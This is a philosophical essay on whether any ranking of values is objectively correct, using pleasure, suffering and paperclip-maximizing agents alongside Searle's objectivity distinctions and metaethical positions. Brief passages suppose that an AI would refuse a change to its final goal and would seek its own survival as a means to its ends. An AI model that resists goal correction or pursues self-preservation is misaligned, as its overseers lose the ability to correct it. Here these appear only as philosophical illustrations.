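# Can One Ranking of Values Be Objectively Correct?

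## Three agents, three rankings, and the question about them

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that studies what judgements about good and bad mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. Value theory covers which things are good and how they compare. Both fields address whether some concerns matter more than others as a matter of fact, or only from the point of view of whoever has them. Most people would say that a child's pain matters more than a paperclip, but it is much harder to say what makes that true, and whether it would still be true for someone who cared only about paperclips.

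Imagine three agents. The pleasure agent wants as much pleasure in the world as possible, no matter whose. The suffering agent wants as little suffering as possible. The paperclip agent wants as many paperclips as possible. Each is coherent, knows all the relevant facts, and ultimately cares about only one thing. The pleasure agent, for example, cares about suffering only when it interferes with pleasure.

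Suppose the three agents must choose among three possible worlds. Carnival is crowded, and many of its creatures are ecstatic while some are in agony. Garden holds a few mildly contented animals and no pain. Factory is almost entirely machinery, with a handful of attendants whose lives are partly pleasant and partly miserable.

| World | Pleasure | Suffering | Paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
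| Carnival | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Factory | 5 | 5 | 1,000,000 |

The pleasure agent puts Carnival first, then Garden, then Factory. The suffering agent prefers Garden to Factory and Factory to Carnival. The paperclip agent wants Factory, failing that Carnival, and Garden last. Nobody has misread the table, and all three would fill it in the same way. (Counting pleasure and suffering in units is a convenience, and a contested one.)

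The first two agents resemble recognisable kinds of people, but the third comes from writing about artificial intelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making paperclips. The wiki entry *Paperclip maximizer* traces the idea to a mailing-list message by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and explains that paperclips were chosen because they lack the emotional weight of a goal like curing cancer.

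Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that such an agent is coherent because a search for effective plans can serve any goal, so more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, adds that the agent would not reason its way out of its goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them. A paperclip agent would likewise refuse a pill that made it benevolent, because fewer paperclips would result.

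Neither writer concludes from this that paperclips are as good a thing to care about as any other. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he leaves open whether a very intelligent agent might still fall short of full rationality. He illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. This man could plan flawlessly, but his preference might still be irrational, and the same is true of the paperclip agent.

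### What a value ranking is

A value ranking is an ordering of outcomes or ends from better to worse. A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (if both hold, the two tie). It is transitive if A ≽ B and B ≽ C imply A ≽ C. The three agents' rankings have both properties because each comes from a single column of numbers, and the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive.

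A ranking that draws on more than one column is harder to construct. Majority vote among the three agents, for example, produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Carnival beats Garden by two votes to one, Garden beats Factory by two to one, and Factory beats Carnival by two to one.

A ranking can also be useful without being complete. For example, a rule could count one world as at least as good as another whenever it has at least as much pleasure and no more suffering. Under this rule, Garden is better than Factory, which has less pleasure and more suffering. Carnival has more pleasure than either but also more suffering, so the rule doesn't rank it against them. Paperclips don't affect the ranking. Someone could therefore hold that the correct ranking gives paperclips no value, but that there is no fact about whether Carnival is better than Garden. The case against the paperclip agent could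 succeed even if the disagreement between the other two agents has no correct answer.

A ranking also doesn't show whether anything in it is good, since the best of three outcomes may still be bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* counts the relation between "good" and "better" among the subject's basic issues.

Yudkowsky argues that words like "better" and "ought" refer to one particular ordering of outcomes. In his view, the paperclip agent follows a different ordering, "contains more paperclips than," and has no view about which outcomes are better. The questions it asks itself, such as how many paperclips a plan would yield, are all questions of fact. If he is right, the three agents are not all answering the same question, and the agent that turns a person into paperclips doesn't disagree with its victim about the value of human life.

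We could also imagine a paperclip agent that believes Factory is the better world and argues for it. But the contrast helps to show what is in dispute. People agree that Factory contains the most paperclips and that the paperclip agent prefers it. They disagree about whether one ranking is correct for every agent, including agents who care nothing for what it favours. Such a ranking, if one exists, is called a privileged ranking.

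### Valuing something for its own sake

Rankings of ends concern final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, rather than instrumental value, its usefulness for something else. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip that humans make. Given that offer, the suffering agent would eagerly make paperclips and spend the proceeds on anaesthetics. Her daily behaviour might be hard to distinguish from the paperclip agent's until the alien stopped paying, when she would no longer have a reason to make paperclips.

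Bostrom points out that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means, such as their own survival, which lets them keep pursuing those goals. So to compare agents' concerns, we have to look at the final goals behind what they are doing.

Philosophers often speak of "intrinsic" value here, which Zimmerman (2002), in *Intrinsic vs. extrinsic value*, describes as the worth something has "in itself". Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes a strict view on which the intrinsic goodness of a state can depend only on properties that involve no relation to anything else. To test a state, we imagine a universe containing only that state and ask whether that universe would be good. Few people would think a universe containing one paperclip is better than an empty one, but a universe containing one hour of agony seems worse. On a looser view, the goodness of a state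 is the share of the world's overall goodness found in it, which may depend on its surroundings. Someone who thinks pleasure is good except when a person takes it in another's pain needs the looser view.

On both accounts, an agent's caring about something does not by itself settle whether that thing has final value. The paperclip agent values paperclips for their own sake, but that is a fact about the agent. The isolation test is supposed to determine whether paperclips themselves have final value.

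### Three things "less important" can mean

Someone who says that the paperclip agent's concern is objectively less important than the suffering agent's could mean at least three different things.

It could be a claim about value, that a paperclip has less final value than relief from suffering. It could be a claim about fit, that the paperclip agent is mistaken to care as it does because paperclips don't merit that concern. Or it could be a claim about weight, that satisfying the paperclip agent should count for less when someone has to decide between the agents.

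People confuse value with fit, and some philosophers link the two on purpose by tying goodness to what it is correct to love or what people have reason to desire. According to Hurka, part of the dispute is only over whether such claims stand on their own or derive from something more fundamental. Even if the two are linked, the value of what an agent cares about doesn't determine whether her whole pattern of concern is fitting. Suppose a unit of pleasure and the removal of a unit of suffering are equally valuable. Then the suffering agent cares about something no less valuable than what the pleasure agent cares about. She may still be at fault, because she would do nothing to give anyone pleasure, and that indifference doesn't fit the value pleasure would have. Or suppose pleasure is worth somewhat less than relief. The pleasure agent would then care about the less valuable thing, but he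 wouldn't be mistaken to care about pleasure as such, and if he makes an error, it is that he cares about nothing else.

Weight is separate from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes claims that something is good from claims that it is good *for* someone, which are usually about that person's welfare. If the paperclip agent could feel, and were wretched whenever paperclips were scarce, one could think paperclips worthless and its passion for them absurd, and still hold that its misery counts as much as anyone else's misery of the same intensity.

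Suppose instead that the paperclip agent is a machine that feels nothing, and that a second unfeeling machine has the sole goal of preventing suffering. On the view that only beings with feelings have a welfare, neither machine has any interests to weigh. Both therefore score zero in a count of interests, even though their aims differ in value as much as before.

Bostrom writes that at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, should get a significant share of the benefits a superintelligence could bring. This is close to a pure claim about weight, because he doesn't first rank what each of them would do with the share. *Being nicer than Clippy* describes a battle between humans and machines over whether to turn the galaxies into "Fun" or paperclips. In that setting, it is easier to confuse an agent's weight with the worth of its goals. If agents are nothing more than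 promoters of a pattern, such as paperclips or "Fun", then asking how much an agent should count looks like asking how much its pattern is worth.

When people ask whether one ranking of values could be correct, they are most often asking about value, and almost as often about fit. Weight is a question about how to treat agents, and someone could answer it without answering the other two.

### Claims about value and claims about those claims

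"Suffering matters more than paperclips" is a first-order claim because it takes a position on what is good or bad, or what to do. "It would be true that suffering matters more than paperclips even if nobody cared about suffering" is a second-order claim because it is about the status of the first claim. Smart (1984) distinguishes questions in ethics from questions about ethics. He says that whether it could ever be right to wage a nuclear war is a question in ethics, while questions about the meaning and use of ethical language are questions about ethics.

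The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie relied heavily on this distinction. His *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) opens with the statement that there are no objective values. In a passage reprinted in Humanities LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, he insists that this is a second-order view and that views of the two orders are "not merely distinct but completely independent". Someone could hold strong and thoroughly conventional moral views while believing they are only attitudes and policies that he and others share. Someone else could reject all established morality and believe that its corruption is an objective truth. So Mackie can consistently condemn cruelty while denying that its badness is part of the fabric of the world.

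Lecture notes from Pomona College raise an obvious doubt. Somebody who learns that alchemy is false will presumably stop believing particular recipes for turning metals into gold, so why should people keep their moral beliefs after learning that there are no moral facts? The comparison has some force against Mackie in particular. On the usual reading, he also thinks that people claim objective truth when they make ordinary moral statements, and that those statements are therefore false. Mackie's conventional man escapes the objection only because he no longer makes that claim. He still opposes cruelty, and his opposition doesn't depend on a theory of moral facts in the way the recipes depend on alchemy. That seems enough to save Mackie's logical point, but it doesn't settle whether people who gave up the theory would go on caring in the same way.

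Mackie also thought the second-order question mattered. In a passage collected on the quotations page *J. L. Mackie*, he grants that people could have exactly the same concerns in a world with objective values and a world without them. But he holds that the two worlds would still differ, because only in the first would something validate some of those concerns. A privileged ranking might therefore exist without changing how any of the three agents behaves.

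### The main positions

Philosophers disagree about what status a first-order claim can have, roughly along the lines that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* lays out. The entry is about moral facts, but the positions it describes also apply to value in general. We can test each one on the claim that suffering matters more than paperclips.

Moral realists hold that some value claims are true and that nobody's attitudes to the matter make them true. Naturalist realists think these facts are part of the world that science describes, as they would be if goodness were simply the production of happiness. On their view, the claim about suffering could be true in much the way that a claim about health is true. Non-naturalist realists agree that such facts exist but deny that any scientific description could capture them. They can accept that suffering matters more, while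 holding that no list of facts about nerve signals and bent wire amounts to that fact.

Non-objectivists also think that value claims can be true, but they hold that attitudes make them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the analogy of a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone thinks but is worth $1,000 only because people value it as they do. On this view, suffering matters more than paperclips because some person or group cares more about it, so whether the claim is true depends on whose attitudes count. If each speaker's own attitudes count, the suffering agent says something true when she claims that suffering matters more, and so does the paperclip agent when it denies this.

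Error theorists think value claims are meant to state truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that none of them is true, much as an atheist thinks no claim about what God wants is true. They reject the claim that suffering matters more than paperclips, but also the claims that it matters less and that the two matter equally. Mackie is the standard example, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was neither an error theorist nor any other kind of moral nihilist.

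Noncognitivists deny that value judgements are attempts to state facts. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer thought that calling stealing wrong expresses a feeling about it, as a tone of horror would. On this account, somebody who says that suffering matters more than paperclips is expressing greater concern about suffering than about paperclips. If the paperclip agent disagrees, their attitudes conflict, but neither holds a false belief.

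None of these positions determines which of the three agents has the correct ranking. A realist could in principle agree with the paperclip agent that Factory is the best of the three worlds, whatever anyone feels about it. Realism also doesn't guarantee that one ranking holds for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who believes that different values apply to different castes because that is how the universe objectively is. Conversely, a non-objectivist could hold that a single set of attitudes fixes one ranking for all agents, including the paperclip agent.

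## Objective as a kind of judgement and objective as a kind of existence

Two people can both call suffering "objectively" bad and mean different things, because the word can describe a judgement or the thing being judged. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher John Searle (1995) calls the first sense epistemic, meaning about knowledge, and the second ontological, meaning about existence. A judgement is epistemically objective if its truth doesn't depend on how anyone feels. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists whether or not any mind experiences it.

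In *Searle vs Lawson*, a later piece against relativism about truth, Searle contrasts the judgement that Rembrandt was born in 1606 with the judgement that he was the greatest painter who ever lived. Historians can settle the birth date from documents, whatever they think of the paintings. Two critics who knew every fact about Rembrandt's work could still disagree about his greatness because their tastes differ. Searle's examples for the ontological sense are mountains and molecules, which exist with or without observers, and pains, tickles and itches, which exist only when somebody feels them.

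A judgement can be objective in one sense while its subject matter is subjective in the other, or the reverse. "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" is a matter of taste, but both mountains would exist without any minds. "I now have a pain in my lower back" is about something that exists only because Searle feels it, but its truth doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of backaches. Dowd (2011) makes a similar point about pleasure in *Searle's concept of ontological subjectivity*. If Dowd is feeling pleasure, that is true without qualification, not just true for Dowd, even if nobody else can check.

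Money also combines the two. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill only because people treat it as one, but it isn't a matter of opinion whether Searle has one in his pocket. (Money depends on minds in a different way from pain, since a bill's value isn't itself an experience. Dowd draws this distinction for social status: Barack Obama was the US president only because people recognised him as president, but his presidency wasn't a mental state.)

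### Placing the agents' claims

Searle holds that an object is a screwdriver only because people made it as one, use it as one or regard it as one, whereas its mass and chemical composition don't depend on anybody. On his account, a universe that had never contained a sentient being could contain bent wire but no paperclips. To keep the example simple, suppose that the paperclip agent wants pieces of wire bent into a certain shape, whatever anyone thinks of them.

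| | About things that exist whether or not any mind experiences them | About things that exist only when someone experiences them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epistemically objective | "Factory contains more paperclips than Garden." | "He is in pain." "The suffering agent feels upset about Carnival." |
| Epistemically subjective | "Paperclips are more elegant than staples." | "Nostalgia is a lovelier feeling than excitement." |

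The claim that the suffering agent feels upset belongs in the top row even though it reports an attitude. Searle makes the same point about screwdrivers. An object is a screwdriver only relative to the people who regard it as one, but it is a fact about those people that they regard it that way. The pleasure agent can likewise discover what upsets the suffering agent without being upset by it.

Searle also says the difference between the rows is a matter of degree. For example, whether "The attendants in Factory are badly paid" is true depends on both a wage that anyone could look up and a view about how much is enough.

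The claim "his pain matters more than her pleasure" is harder to place. It goes in the right-hand column because it is about a pain and a pleasure, but its row depends on which metaethical position is correct. Moral realists would put it in the top row. So would error theorists, although they think it is false, because a false claim can still be epistemically objective, as "Rembrandt was born in 1850" is. A non-objectivist who thinks its truth depends on the speaker's own feelings would put it in the bottom row. But a non-objectivist who thinks it means that most people care more about his pain should put it in the top row, because anyone could check it with a survey. Noncognitivists don't think it states a fact, so for them it doesn't strictly belong anywhere in the table, although the bottom row comes closest.

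We therefore can't use the table to find out whether his pain really matters more. We would first need to know what, if anything, makes such a claim true, and even then a place in the top row wouldn't show that the claim was true.

Pain and pleasure can't exist without minds, but it doesn't follow that the importance of pain depends on what any mind thinks about it. A realist can consistently say that pain exists only when someone feels it and that its badness doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, so it would still be bad even if everyone, including the person in pain, thought otherwise.

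Searle doesn't argue for putting judgements of value in the bottom row. In *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (2014), he says that whether Van Gogh was a better painter than Gauguin is, "as people like to say", a matter of subjective opinion. He is appealing to how people talk, and someone who believes in facts about artistic merit would reject that appeal. Duranceau (2021), in *Objectivité des valeurs*, a survey of what moral philosophers have meant by "objective", notes that Searle wasn't specifically concerned with morality and didn't base his scheme on a study of how moral philosophers use the word.

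Searle comes closest to an argument about values when he discusses biological functions. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood, but calling this its *function* adds an assumption that survival is valuable. If people thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, a noisier heart would be a better heart. Searle concludes that the values people attribute to nature are relative to observers. He adds that claims about observer-relative features can still be epistemically objective, such as the claim that earthquakes are bad for real estate values.

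All of these are claims about what serves an end that somebody already has. The three agents could agree on every such claim, including which world best serves each of their ends, and still disagree about which ends have final value. To extend the heart example to final value, Searle would also need the premise that nothing is worth having except relative to someone's purposes. Realists about suffering would deny this premise. They could say that an animal in pain is worse off whether or not anyone has assigned it a purpose, while a heart is not worse off for being quiet.

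### Existing and being knowable

A fact can be independent of minds even if nobody can establish it. At noon on 1 January 1950, the world contained some exact number of paperclips, but nobody counted them, and many have since rusted or been scrapped, so no investigation could now recover the figure. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* (1998) gives two other examples, events in a distant galaxy and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. It describes both as things that we understand but are in principle unable to resolve. That seems too strong for Goldbach's conjecture, since the lack of a proof so far doesn't show that none is possible, but the galaxy example still supports the point.

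Conversely, a fact can depend on minds and be easy to establish. A loaf costs two pounds only because of what buyers and sellers think and do, but any shopper can read the price. Searle argues that economics and linguistics can be objective sciences for this reason, even though money and language wouldn't exist without people's attitudes. He also defends the science of consciousness against several neurobiologists who told him it was impossible because science is objective and consciousness is subjective. He replies that science needs its claims to be epistemically objective, while consciousness is subjective only in the ontological sense. An anaesthetist who checks whether a patient is still in pain is asking a factual question about an experience.

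It is also a mistake to infer what a thing is from how we come to know it. *How can Searle avoid property dualism?* applies this to the brain. None of us can experience our own brain as a brain "from the inside", and the paper argues that people who overlook this limitation go on to draw conclusions about what the mind is. A thought doesn't feel like nerve cells firing, but that may be because of how introspection works rather than what thoughts are.

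The difference between existing and being knowable matters to the argument over value rankings. Even if nobody can work out whether Carnival is better than Garden, there may still be a fact about which is better. Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer who argues that science can answer moral questions, has relied on this point. Discover's *The Moral Landscape* quotes a letter in which he replied to critics who asked how anyone could measure well-being. He said they had confused answers in practice with answers in principle.

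Harris is right that the lack of a method doesn't prove the lack of an answer, although measuring well-being raises other difficulties. But we believe there was a correct paperclip total in 1950 because we know what would have made a figure correct. Someone could have counted the paperclips. To believe there is an unknown fact about whether Carnival or Garden is better, we would need a comparable account of what makes one world better than the other. Such an account might support the conclusion that there is an answer in principle, but we can't use that conclusion in place of the account.

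The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers consider a class of claims more objective if they could be true or false even though we could never find out which. On this test, claims about distant galaxies are more objective than claims about morality or comedy. According to the entry, there is little temptation to think that an action could be wrong, or a joke funny, if even our best efforts could never reveal it.

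When people say "we'll never know whether it was the right decision", they usually mean that they will never know all the consequences. The choice between Carnival and Garden removes this complication because the amounts of pleasure and suffering are given. Carnival passes the test only if it could be better even when no amount of thought by anyone could reveal it. That sounds odd, which is some evidence that we don't think of value the way we think of galaxies. But a privileged ranking doesn't have to pass the test, because a ranking could be correct for every agent and also be one that careful thought would always discover.

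### Does Searle run two kinds of subjectivity together?

Searle sometimes describes epistemically objective claims as ones that we can settle as a matter of fact, and sometimes as ones whose truth doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes. Only the second description fits a claim about how many paperclips there were in 1950, since nobody can settle the number but it doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The table follows the second description, so the claim belongs in the top row.

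A related objection is that Searle confuses epistemic subjectivity with evaluative subjectivity. On this view, a state is epistemically subjective if one person has a private way of knowing about it. Suppose a brain scanner indicates that Peter gets more pleasure from apples than from bananas, but to Peter it feels the other way round. If a feeling is simply how it seems to the person who has it, then Peter is right and the scanner is wrong. His pleasure is therefore subjective epistemically as well as ontologically. According to the objection, Searle's comparisons of painters illustrate instead that some judgements depend on values. This would weaken his defence of a science of consciousness, because he would have shown only that reports of pain differ from verdicts on painters, not that everyone can check them.

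Part of this dispute is over the word "subjective", which the objection uses in a common way. The philosopher Martin Lipman notes a strong tendency to understand the subjectivity of the mental as an epistemic matter, a difference between having an experience and observing someone else have it. Van Gulick, in *Consciousness, Subjective Facts, and Physicalism*, writes of "subjective facts in the epistemic sense", which he takes from Thomas Nagel's article about what it is like to be a bat. Searle's definition concerns what the truth of a judgement depends on. If Peter knows better than the scanner whether "Peter enjoys bananas more" is true, there must be a fact that he knows, so his private access doesn't make the judgement subjective in Searle's sense.

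The objection is stronger against Searle's claim that a science of consciousness could be completely adequate. If Peter's report always overrides the scan, the science can never be more reliable than its subjects' reports. That is a serious limit, but because people forget, lie and describe their feelings badly, researchers would still have reason to compare Peter's reports with his behaviour and brain activity.

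The objection is also right that being private differs from being evaluative. "He is in pain" is about something private but doesn't evaluate anything. "His pain matters more than her pleasure" does, and would even if everybody could see his pain and her pleasure on a screen. But being evaluative is not enough to make this claim subjective. A realist agrees that it evaluates and denies that anyone's feelings make it true. All sides can accept the label "evaluative subjectivity" if it means only that a judgement is about value. But if it means that the judgement's truth depends on the judge's values, using it assumes an answer to the question about the three agents.

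### Other things people mean by "objective"

Older texts may also reverse the meanings of "objective" and "subjective." Tate's *Objective Suffering* (2025), drawing on the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, reports that before the seventeenth century "objective" referred to things as they appear to consciousness, and "subjective" to things as they are in themselves. Daston and Galison trace the modern idea to efforts to keep the observer's own contribution out of science. In the nineteenth century, for instance, laboratory journals changed from a place for creative synthesis to records of pure observation.

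That history helps to explain why "objective" can still mean impartial or free from bias. Duranceau sorts moral philosophers' explanations of the word into five groups, according to whether they take it to mean existing independently of the mind, existing outside the mind, independent of anyone's will, impartial, or universally valid. He argues that all five reduce to Searle's ontological and epistemic senses, but that a lack of bias can't guarantee epistemic objectivity. An unbiased researcher may still reason badly or leave out some of the data.

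The three agents illustrate how little impartiality settles. The pleasure agent wants pleasure no matter whose it is, the suffering agent is equally impartial about suffering, and the paperclip agent has no favourites among paperclips. None is biased towards itself, yet they rank the three worlds differently.

"Objective" could also mean agreed upon, but agreement is no better at picking out a correct ranking. If the paperclip agent drugged everyone into sharing its goal, everyone would agree that Factory is the best world. Few people would take this as evidence that the agent had been right.

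Because "objective" has many senses, the same theory can count as objectivist in one sense and subjectivist in another. *some thoughts on concepts of objective* (2010), a blog post about the debate over Harris, observes that his position is in one way subjectivist, because he bases morality on human psychology, as David Hume did, and avoids principles that would apply to all rational creatures whatever their psychology. Applying to all rational creatures is the sense of "objective" that matters most for a privileged ranking, since such a ranking would have to apply even to a paperclip agent without human psychology.

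The senses are easily confused in Tate's subject, a dispute in bioethics over whether suffering is subjective or objective. He writes that if suffering is subjective, in that it depends on first-person experience, nobody can challenge a person's report of it, whereas if it is objective, people can be wrong about whether they are suffering. With Searle's distinction, we can accept that suffering exists only when someone feels it and still allow that a person might exaggerate it, or remember a miserable holiday as a happy one.

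Tate wants to get beyond the dichotomy, and he tentatively defines suffering as the experience of a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. If "ought" here means what really ought to be the case, then nobody could count the units of suffering for Carnival in our table of worlds without first making judgements of value. We should therefore treat suffering in the three worlds as felt distress, which all three agents could recognise without agreeing on how things ought to be.

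### "Suffering is real, so its badness is an objective fact"

This inference is tempting, and it looks respectable when someone spells it out:

- Suffering is real.
- So there are objective facts about suffering.
- One fact about suffering is that it is bad.
- So it is an objective fact that suffering is bad.

Suffering is real, although it is ontologically subjective. There are also epistemically objective facts about it, such as that a particular patient is in pain. But it is a mistake to count its badness among these facts without further argument. Mount Everest is also real, and there are objective facts about it, yet Searle uses its beauty as an example of something that isn't a matter of objective fact. The paperclip agent could argue in the same way that paperclips are real and so their goodness is an objective fact. If anything, its premise is stronger, since paperclips exist even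 when nobody is experiencing them.

A variant starts from people's attitudes. Nearly everyone who suffers wants the suffering to stop, and that desire is a real brain state. But the fact that an attitude exists doesn't show that it is correct. In a reply to Harris in Discover, the writer notes that his opinion that *The Wire* is the best television show of all time reflects the state of certain neurons in his brain, but this is no evidence that the show really is the best.

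Harris's own argument is more careful. In the podcast episode *Facts & Values*, he says that morality is subjective in the ontological sense, because it rests on the experiences of conscious beings, but that we can still be epistemically objective about it. We can be epistemically objective about the experiences, but to extend this to morality he also needs a premise that connects experience with value, such as that "better" means "containing more well-being". *some thoughts on concepts of objective* reads him as defining right and wrong in roughly this way.

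Such a definition would make many moral claims factual. But the paperclip agent could define "better" as "containing more paperclips", and its claims would become factual too. Harris would need a reason to prefer his definition, and the existence of conscious creatures isn't enough. He might reply that suffering differs from paperclips because its badness is part of how it feels. That would be a new argument, and much more promising than inferring "objectively bad" from "real".

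People also make the opposite mistake when they infer that the badness of suffering is only a matter of opinion because suffering exists only in the mind. Pain exists only in the mind too, yet whether someone is in pain is not a matter of opinion. Searle finds the same confusion in relativists about truth, who infer that a statement's truth is relative to a point of view because every statement is made from one. The suffering agent speaks from her own point of view when she says that his pain matters more than her pleasure. But she also speaks from it when she says that Factory contains a million paperclips, and nobody thinks that the number of paperclips depends on who is counting.

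## What "independent of desires" can mean

Realists who say that the badness of suffering doesn't depend on what anyone wants must still accept that it depends on minds, because without minds there would be no suffering. Something valuable or bad could depend on minds in three ways. A mind could cause it to exist, it could itself be a mental state, or someone's attitudes could make it valuable or bad. Only the third conflicts with attitude-independence.

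Cars depend on minds causally, because people design and build them, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a car goes on existing whatever anyone is thinking. An older version of the entry uses the example of global warming. The planet wouldn't be heating up if humanity had preferred bicycles and solar power, yet it would be wrongheaded to call global warming "just subjective". Similarly, a torturer's intentions may cause somebody's agony, but that doesn't settle what makes the agony bad.

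A price, such as the diamond's $1,000, depends on minds for as long as it exists, whereas a car depends on them only to come into existence. The older entry compares a gold nugget with a thousand-dollar bill of the same value. If the relevant authorities decided that the nugget was worth twice as much, the two would stop being equal in value at once, with no chain of events in between. If everybody died tomorrow, the nugget would still be gold, but it would no longer be worth the same as the bill. Non-objectivists think value depends on minds in the way a price does.

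That leaves things that are themselves mental. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord objected to making mind-independence a general requirement for realism, because nobody could then be a realist about psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if Mary believes something, her belief is in her mind, but our judging that she has it doesn't make it true that she does. We could all be wrong about what Mary believes, and perhaps Mary could be too.

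Hedonists, who think that only pleasure has final value, can likewise hold that pleasure is good whatever anyone thinks of it, even when the person feeling it feels guilty and wishes he weren't enjoying himself.

### What has value and what gives it value

Rønnow-Rasmussen (2003), in *Subjectivism and Objectivism*, explains the underlying distinction with a chess example from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. A white rook on a1 can take the black queen on a7 because no piece stands between them. That is a fact about the position on the board, but the position permits the move only because a social convention upholds the rules of chess. If we put a pawn in the way, the move becomes illegal under the same rules, and if we change how rooks move, it may become illegal in the same position.

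We can divide up value in the same way. An hour of pleasure may be what has the value (the "bearer"), and how the hour feels may be what makes it valuable. There may also be something that plays the part of the rules, by making a feeling of this kind count in something's favour. Subjectivists, as Rønnow-Rasmussen defines them, think people's attitudes do this, and objectivists deny it.

Realists and non-objectivists can agree about which things have value. A non-objectivist could accept that only pleasure has final value, that it is valuable because of how it feels, and that the features that make it good don't include anyone's opinion of it. She would add only that the feeling matters because people care about it. A realist could put attitudes on his list of valuable things, perhaps because he thinks gratitude is good and malice is bad. So we can't tell whether a theory is attitude-based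 by checking whether its list of goods includes attitudes.

Attitudes might also reveal value without creating it. Rønnow-Rasmussen describes a "spotlight" view, which he takes from Manfred Moritz, on which desiring something for its own sake reveals a value that was already there. On this view, the suffering agent's horror at Carnival could be how she detects that agony is bad, and the paperclip agent's indifference could be a failure to detect value.

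Small changes in wording can matter here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three formulas that someone might have in mind when claiming that goodness depends on Mary's attitudes:

- Something is good if and only if Mary approves of it.
- Something is good if and only if Mary would approve of it in certain circumstances.
- Something is good if and only if it merits Mary's approval.

A realist could accept the formula about merit, because Mary might never approve of something that merits her approval. The formula about what Mary *would* approve of is harder to classify, because it can hold even if Mary doesn't exist, just as a vase can be fragile even if nothing ever breaks it. Roderick Firth, who explained goodness by the reactions of an imaginary ideal observer, called his theory objectivist because it could be true of a universe without any minds. But in his theory things are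 still good because the observer would approve of them, so the theory isn't attitude-independent in the sense that matters here.

### Whose attitudes?

The philosopher Michael Huemer requires that there be facts about right and wrong that don't constitutively depend on observers' attitudes towards what they are evaluating, as the blogger Matt (2021) restates it in *Can a Divine Command Theory Vindicate the Objectivity of Morality*. The word "constitutively" still allows for causal dependence, such as global warming's dependence on human choices. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Huemer's matching definition of subjectivists as those who think that a thing's goodness consists in how some individual or group reacts to it, or is inclined to react. The reviewer notes that this definition is broad enough to cover cultural relativism, ideal observer theory and the theory that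 God's commands make acts right or wrong.

It is less clear who counts as an observer. Suppose Anna wants her letters burned after her death. Ben, her executor, has to decide whether to burn them, and Clara judges his decision.

We could exclude only the attitudes of Clara, who is making the judgement. Warenski's *Defending Moral Mind-Independence* describes a related sense of mind-independence, in which "judging something to be morally wrong does not thereby make it morally wrong." But this is a weak requirement. Someone who thinks that right acts are the ones she most deeply wants could accept it, because she might misjudge what she wants. And if the approval of Ben's village made his decision right, its rightness wouldn't depend on Clara's attitudes, but it would still depend on the villagers' attitudes.

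Sometimes the attitudes that matter belong to someone other than the judge. Dasgupta's *Objectivity as a Normative Notion (Twice Over)* (2025) discusses John MacFarlane's theory of taste, on which the truth of my judgement that asparagus is tasty depends on the palate of whoever assesses the judgement. If objectivity required independence only from the judge's attitudes, we would have to call this an objective theory of taste.

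Excluding only Ben's attitudes comes closer to the independence required for a privileged ranking, because such a ranking has to be correct even for an agent who doesn't care. But the village's attitudes could again determine what is right for him.

Excluding Anna's attitudes seems to rule out preference utilitarianism, the view that outcomes are better the more they satisfy people's preferences. That looks like a mistake, because a preference utilitarian can hold that frustrating a desire is bad, and that this is a fact whatever anyone thinks about it. If we excluded everyone's attitudes and all other mental states from any role, almost no moral theory would be left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses theories based on happiness, the will, imaginary agreements and human needs, and says it is hard to think of a serious theory on which moral facts don't depend on mental activity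 in any way.

A better answer is to exclude everyone's attitudes, but only from the role that the rules play in chess. The preference utilitarian thinks the whole situation, in which Anna wants her letters burned and Ben keeps them, is bad. Her desire is part of that situation, but on this view the situation would be bad even if nobody disapproved of it. If Anna herself believed in self-denial and thought it good for people to have their wishes thwarted, the preference utilitarian would say that she was wrong.

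Huemer's wording gives this result only if we evaluate the satisfaction of Anna's desire rather than the burning itself. The goodness of the burning depends on her attitude towards it, so the wording makes it subjective, but the wording allows the goodness of satisfying her desire to be objective. The preference utilitarian should therefore say that satisfying the desire has final value, and that burning the letters is good only as a way of satisfying it. Somebody could still object that Anna is an observer too, and that the frustration of her desire is bad only from her point of view. But that is a rival theory of value, and the definition doesn't show which theory is true.

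If preference utilitarianism counts every desire, even a machine's, it also has the odd implication that the paperclip agent's desire gives Factory some value, as an attitude-independent fact. Paperclips themselves would still have no final value.

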